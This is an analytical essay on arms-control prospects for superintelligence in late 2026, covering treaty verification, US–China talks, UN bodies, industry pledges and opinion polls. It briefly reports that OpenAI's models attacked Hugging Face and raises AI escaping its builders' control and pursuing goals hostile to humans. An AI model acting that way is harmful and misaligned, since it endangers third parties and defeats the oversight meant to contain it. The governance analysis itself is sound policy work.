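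Katzke and Futerman accept that states probably can't control AI in general. They argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence is different, because a project to build it would be easy to distinguish from most civilian AI and, until it succeeded, would have few links to the rest of the economy. Rivals could see its enormous data centres from outside, and a government could keep those centres separate from the computers its military used. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed far fewer chips.

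The argument fits a separate government project better than the industry of 2026. The leading companies train general-purpose models, sell access to them and use them to help develop the next generation, so a model that brings a company closer to superintelligence may also be its next commercial product. Observers also cannot safely judge a project by its owner's ordinary business, since LongCat 2.0 was trained by Meituan, which is mainly a food delivery company.

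Inspectors may be able to tell training from other computing, for instance by measuring a chip's electric current, as Gargiulo and Kulp did. But such measurements don't show whether a training run is meant to produce a better office assistant or a system that can automate AI research, and one run could produce both.

A treaty can avoid judging intentions by banning every training run above a certain size. Size is much easier to measure than purpose, and the rule would treat companies and armies alike. Part of Katzke and Futerman's claim therefore still holds, as long as dangerous projects remain much larger than permitted ones. But the ban would also block some valuable civilian systems, which states have usually tried to avoid in arms control, and it would work less well as the computation needed for a given capability fell.

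The claim that a project would have few links to the economy is weaker. Data centres that train advanced models may also serve hospitals, banks and government departments, and Pendleton and his colleagues warn that AI is becoming part of critical infrastructure. Developers could move the largest training runs to separate sites, as Katzke and Futerman suggest, and a treaty could require this. Inspectors would then see fewer unrelated secrets, though they would still have to check the other sites for forbidden training.

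Even nuclear technology does not fit the description in *The Manhattan Trap*. Vaynman and Volpe classify its civilian and military uses as hard to distinguish, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also make material for bombs. States accepted intrusive inspections largely because nuclear plants were separate from other civilian and military activity, and inspecting them revealed little about other military forces. For AI, separating dangerous work from the rest of the economy may therefore matter more than making it easy to distinguish from harmless work.

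### Surviving a violator

The nuclear regime still exists although North Korea broke its rules and built a bomb. A superintelligence regime might not survive one successful violation. Baruch assumed in 1946 that no nation would start a war with only one bomb. A first superintelligence could be far more useful than a first bomb, because its owner could run many copies of it and use it to help design its successors. If it gave the violator a decisive advantage, the other members might have no chance to restore the agreement. If the violator lost control of it, punishing the violator would not stop it.

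Zaidi and Dafoe also note that additional bombs bring a country little more security once it can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack, but they see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being valuable. Nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities before governments began negotiating, whereas the danger from advanced AI is harder to picture and the case for it is more theoretical. Zaidi and Dafoe judge the present more favourable in one respect, because the great powers' interests are less directly opposed than those of the United States and the Soviet Union were in the 1940s.

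How much this difference matters depends on what the first superintelligence could do. If it brought a sudden and overwhelming advantage, the nuclear record would be a poor guide. The record would be a better guide if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive, because a violator could then become much stronger without being able to dictate to everyone else, and the others might still force it to negotiate.

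Slowing violators down would be valuable even in that worst case. At least five NPT members (Iraq, North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria) have broken their nuclear obligations since 1970, but only North Korea is known to have built a bomb. If such events happen at random at a steady rate of r a year, the chance of none in T years is

e^(−rT)

A regime that states often break can still prevent most violators from succeeding. At a rate of five violations in 56 years, the chance of going 20 years without one is only 17 percent, but it rises to 70 percent if we count only the one violation that succeeded. These figures are very rough because they come from a handful of cases, and the rates for superintelligence could be much higher or lower.

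Having to work in secret slows a violator. Iraq spent about a decade on hidden enrichment without producing a bomb. A covert AI project would have to buy chips through intermediaries, keep its sites small and recruit people who might talk. With fewer chips, a large training run could take years instead of months.

*When the World's at Stake*, an analysis in War on the Rocks, argues that people often misunderstand the effects of violations and that arms control is possible even when relations are tense. A violation can lead states to strengthen a regime, as Iraq's did by prompting the Additional Protocol. Members of a superintelligence agreement could learn from a violation only if they caught it before the violator's project succeeded. They would therefore need to treat small breaches, such as a few hundred undeclared chips, far more seriously than governments treated North Korea's missing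 plutonium in 1992.

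## What governments, companies and the public have accepted so far

A superintelligence regime needs binding rules, checks by rivals, penalties and enough members to include every likely builder if it is to catch small breaches in time. By early December 2026, governments had agreed to none of these for superintelligence. The United States and China had promised to talk and to warn each other about serious incidents, and the leading American companies had promised to police themselves.

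### Washington and Beijing in September

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The May agenda included AI guardrails (limits that keep AI from doing serious harm), but The Next Web saw little new policy in what Trump said afterwards. They created a Board of Trade, but the Council on Foreign Relations thought it was meant for uncontroversial goods and would leave out AI and advanced chips.

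On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents that threaten national security. The talks left out American controls on chip exports, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Trump then played down the whole subject. He said on 24 September that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Yet officials from the two countries had just held what Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called their first AI dialogue. (Officials had also met about AI in Geneva in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president.)

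After the summit, the US and Chinese governments each published a list of results. Both lists include a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. But the Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" for the talks and places them seventh of eight items.

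*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to raise through the U.S.-China channel, or what each side would tell the other. Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline. Washington and Moscow agreed on the hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere less than two months later. They took another nine years to agree on limits to their long-range missiles.

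An incident channel could stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. It would do very little against a covert builder, who has no reason to report a violation. Governments also can't pass on what their companies don't know, and OpenAI took 12 days to work out that its own models were attacking Hugging Face.

The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. The American and Chinese militaries also agreed to finish a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. For superintelligence, this may matter as much as the AI channel, because a country that suspected a secret project would need to talk to the other side's military before acting drastically.

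### "Joint guardrails" in November

On 10 November Bessent said the US and Chinese governments also expected to share ways of testing advanced models, The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He gave no start date for the incident channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. A week later neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

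Sharing test methods is a modest but useful step, because a treaty that halts development only after a failed test can't work unless its members trust the same tests. Developers can also share a method without revealing a model's weights.

Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November and said the next day that they "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*, an online review of the Chinese debate). Eight weeks earlier Trump had ruled guardrails out.

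China's account is more cautious. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI always stays under human control. Xinhua reports no agreement on guardrails, only a new agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship in general. Trump may have been describing an understanding that China didn't want to publicize, or he may have mistaken a friendly conversation for a commitment. Their next meeting, planned for the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, may show which explanation is right.

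Bessent gave one specific example of what Trump and Xi had agreed, and he described it in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and then that no major military operation should start without a human (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters report in AsiaOne, 2026). The second version is much narrower, since it would let AI make smaller decisions alone. By late November neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

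Biden and Xi had made a similar statement in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more weapons but, like the earlier one, has no inspections. It concerns how armies use AI, so a country could comply with it and still build superintelligence.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead because that lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

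Access to chips is probably the most valuable thing the United States could offer China in return for inspections, so keeping export controls out of the AI talks makes a serious deal harder to reach. That access may also become less valuable to China. Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy because it wanted to develop its own, though he thought Chinese chipmakers were many years behind.

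### The warning in Qiushi

On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. It said AI could then develop goals that conflict with what people expect of it and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

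The essay is evidence that someone senior in the party considers loss of control a respectable concern. This matters for the trust dilemma, because a government that fears its own superintelligence has less to gain from cheating. But jacquesthibs cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and the essay doesn't call for slowing down.

Chinese companies don't seem to be slowing down either. The AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI a very plain idea. To jacquesthibs, Chinese developers seem increasingly to believe in human-level AI but not yet in superintelligence. If that's right, they may see little reason to give anything up to prevent superintelligence.

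### The United Nations

Almost every country belongs to the UN, and that breadth is the main thing the US–China talks lack. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve as individuals, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments. The Assembly scheduled the dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

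Neither body can restrict anyone, and neither covers military AI. The panel is supposed to summarize research each year without recommending particular policies. It could still help a later treaty if it gave governments a shared account of the danger, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for global warming. The climate panel published its first report in 1990, and governments signed the UN climate convention two years later, but agreeing on the science has not been enough to stop emissions from rising.

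The United States opposes even the UN's AI panel. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accepted the dialogue with China in September but wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance". Stan reports that Kratsios also rejected what he called "a globalist scheme of control" and that Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

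Kratsios opposes giving an inspectorate authority over American data centres. His administration might more easily accept a deal in which two governments check each other, because it wouldn't have to answer to an international body. China prefers arrangements that include more countries. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which might have its headquarters in Shanghai.

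The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules for any company that offers models in the EU, wherever it is based. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP generally have to assess and reduce the most serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Fines for breaking these rules can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law doesn't apply to military projects or to models that a foreign company keeps for its own use abroad, so it would not cover a secret state project.

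### The White House accord

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", which include outside evaluators and independent board oversight, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Trump compared the document to a constitution, called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing".

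An outside evaluator can notice a danger that a company's staff have missed or grown used to, and an independent board can overrule an executive who wants to release a model too early. Both safeguards are worth having, but nobody outside the company can enforce them. The accord mentions future laws or regulations only vaguely, and Basu describes it as formalizing industry self-regulation.

At least two of the signatories, Amodei and the White House, disagreed about what they had signed. Amodei called it only "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for AI safety thanks to the president's leadership. On the same day, OpenAI released products meant to let AI act more independently. Basu also cites a New York Times report from that day that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety concerns raised by staff long before the attacks by its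 models.

Voluntary promises by AI companies have a mixed record. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to publish limits on acceptable risk and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks within those limits. On paper this was a stronger promise than the White House accord, but each company sets its own limits and can change them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. A company that expects its rivals to continue has a reason to drop such a commitment, and might accept a binding rule that covered everyone for the same reason.

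### Pacing the frontier

In the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Employees know better than most outsiders how fast the work is going. They can't commit their employers to anything, but a treaty would depend on people like them to report violations.

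Amodei's plan for pacing AI has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside AI companies and see models before release. Then democracies would coordinate with one another. Finally, countries would coordinate globally, which would have to include China. In November he also outlined an American law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause.

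An embedded evaluator with a duty to report outside the company might have passed on the early signs of trouble that OpenAI's leaders missed before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI now has what *AI #195* (Zvi, 2026) calls "somewhat embedded evaluators". Governments could later let foreign evaluators join such teams, but American evaluators in American companies would do little to reassure Beijing until then.

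The proposed wait barely fits within the American lead. If Chinese developers are seven months behind and don't slow down, American companies could wait 90 days twice and stay ahead, but they would lose the lead during a third wait. Any longer delay would depend on Amodei's third step, which has the least support so far.

Other company heads, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, supported Amodei's September call for a slowdown. Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is meant to control. Strict rules may protect large developers from competition, because they can afford auditors and long safety reviews more easily than small ones. A company that is ahead also gains if the rules stop others from catching up.

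The objection is a good reason to be careful about the details. Rules that applied only above a high compute threshold would exempt small developers, and a government could appoint the evaluators so that companies couldn't choose friendly ones. But a company's self-interest doesn't make its warnings false, and the waiting rule would restrict the leading developers most, because they have the strongest models to build with.

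Critics of the accord and critics of Amodei's plan raise opposing concerns. Companies that regulate themselves can ignore the rules when it suits them, but if they help write binding rules, they may do so in their own favour. An international inspectorate would also risk favouring the companies, because most people who know enough to inspect an AI laboratory have worked in one.

### Calls for a prohibition

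In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which makes a much stricter demand and has attracted far more signatures, over 100,000. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists reach a broad consensus that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

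The statement's early supporters came from different professions and political camps. They included the modern AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the conservative strategist Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was President Barack Obama's national security adviser. The Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao also signed. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had not signed when the statement appeared.

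The signatures on the statement are good evidence of broad alarm but much weaker evidence of support for any one treaty. The statement is short enough that people who disagree about most other things can sign it. It sets no compute threshold and doesn't say who would judge whether a consensus exists, and the draft treaties differ most on these questions. Some supporters might withdraw if the ban put inspectors in university laboratories, as MIRI's draft would. Others might find Aguirre's looser limits too weak.

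### What surveys have found

In September and October 2025, the Future of Life Institute also polled 2,000 American adults for its campaign. Sixty-four percent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 percent supported fast development without regulation.

With a sample of that size, random error is only about two percentage points. The wording is a bigger concern, because the 64 percent combines people who want a permanent ban with people who might be satisfied by a good safety test. "Proven safe" is also easy to agree with when the question doesn't mention a downside.

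Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project surveyed 3,128 American adults for *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025). Asked to choose, 80 percent preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred developing it as quickly as possible even with fewer rules. But 79 percent also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. If the same people answered both questions, at least 59 percent hold both views. Those people might well support a slowdown that included China but oppose one that didn't.

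More recently, an AP-NORC poll of October 2026 found that most American adults think AI is developing too fast.

AI experts are more optimistic about AI than the public. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024. Among the public, 51 percent felt more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15 percent of the experts. But similar shares of both groups, 58 percent of the public and 56 percent of the experts, worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would do too much.

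*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) is the largest survey to ask researchers about extinction, with 2,778 respondents who had published at leading conferences and in leading journals. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. But respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. About 15 percent of those invited took part, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject. They also answered in 2023, before most of the advances that now worry people.

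Chinese respondents are far more positive about AI than American ones. When Ipsos asked people in 32 countries in 2024 whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, 83 percent agreed in China and 39 percent in the United States. The Chinese sample was more urban, educated and wealthy than China's population. Most respondents probably had everyday applications in mind, and someone who likes those could still support a ban on superintelligence. But the result suggests that Chinese leaders face less public pressure to restrain AI than American leaders do.

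Public opinion in other countries matters if an agreement is to have many members. In 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries, not including China, whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53 percent trusted the European Union, 37 percent the United States and 27 percent China. A regime in which only the United States and China had votes would therefore begin with limited trust from the people it was meant to protect.

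### What public support can predict

Large public majorities often fail to produce arms control. In 1999 around 80 percent of Americans told pollsters they wanted the Senate to approve the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would prohibit all nuclear test explosions. The treaty needed 67 votes and got 48. Few voters choose a senator because of a treaty, but the senators who opposed this one cared about it a great deal and doubted that anyone could verify compliance. People could raise the same doubt about a superintelligence treaty.

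Public opinion had more influence in the early 1980s, when most Americans supported a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons and up to a million people demonstrated in New York. President Ronald Reagan never accepted a freeze, but in 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a whole class of missiles. Historians disagree about how much the movement contributed, and the change of leadership in Moscow was at least as important. The case still suggests that voters can give a leader reason to negotiate without deciding the terms.

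Judging by the AI surveys, an American president who reached a verified deal with China would probably not lose much support for it, at least at first. Support might fall once opponents described the drawbacks, such as delayed medical treatments or Chinese inspectors in American data centres. It would probably rise after a serious accident, and a government with a draft treaty ready could then act quickly.

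Leaders' own statements are hardly a better guide. Trump went from rejecting guardrails to announcing them in 57 days and could change his mind again as easily. Signed commitments with inspections are harder to reverse, and that makes them a better measure of progress than either polls or press conferences. The table uses this standard for the position in early December 2026:

| Element of a regime | Status | Details |
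|---|---|---|
| US–China talks on AI risks | Exists | The two governments held a first exchange in September |
| Worldwide scientific advice | Exists | The UN panel has members but no power over governments |
| Binding safety rules for large models | Exists in some places | The EU's AI Act has fines but doesn't cover military projects |
| Outside evaluators in American companies | Partly exists, partly promised | OpenAI has some, and six companies promised outside evaluation |
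| US–China channel for incidents | Promised | Neither side has published a start date or defined an incident |
| Shared methods for testing models | Promised | Bessent expected an exchange of methods |
| Human control of major military decisions | Promised | Bessent described it, without any means of checking |
| "Joint guardrails" | Promised by Trump | Xinhua's account reports no such agreement |
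| International limit on training or chips | Absent | Only draft treaties contain one |
| Inspections by rivals | Absent | Neither government has agreed to admit the other's inspectors |
| International penalties for a dangerous project | Absent | The White House accord is only "morally binding" |
| Wide membership in a binding agreement on superintelligence | Absent | The UN has the members, but the United States opposes giving it this role |
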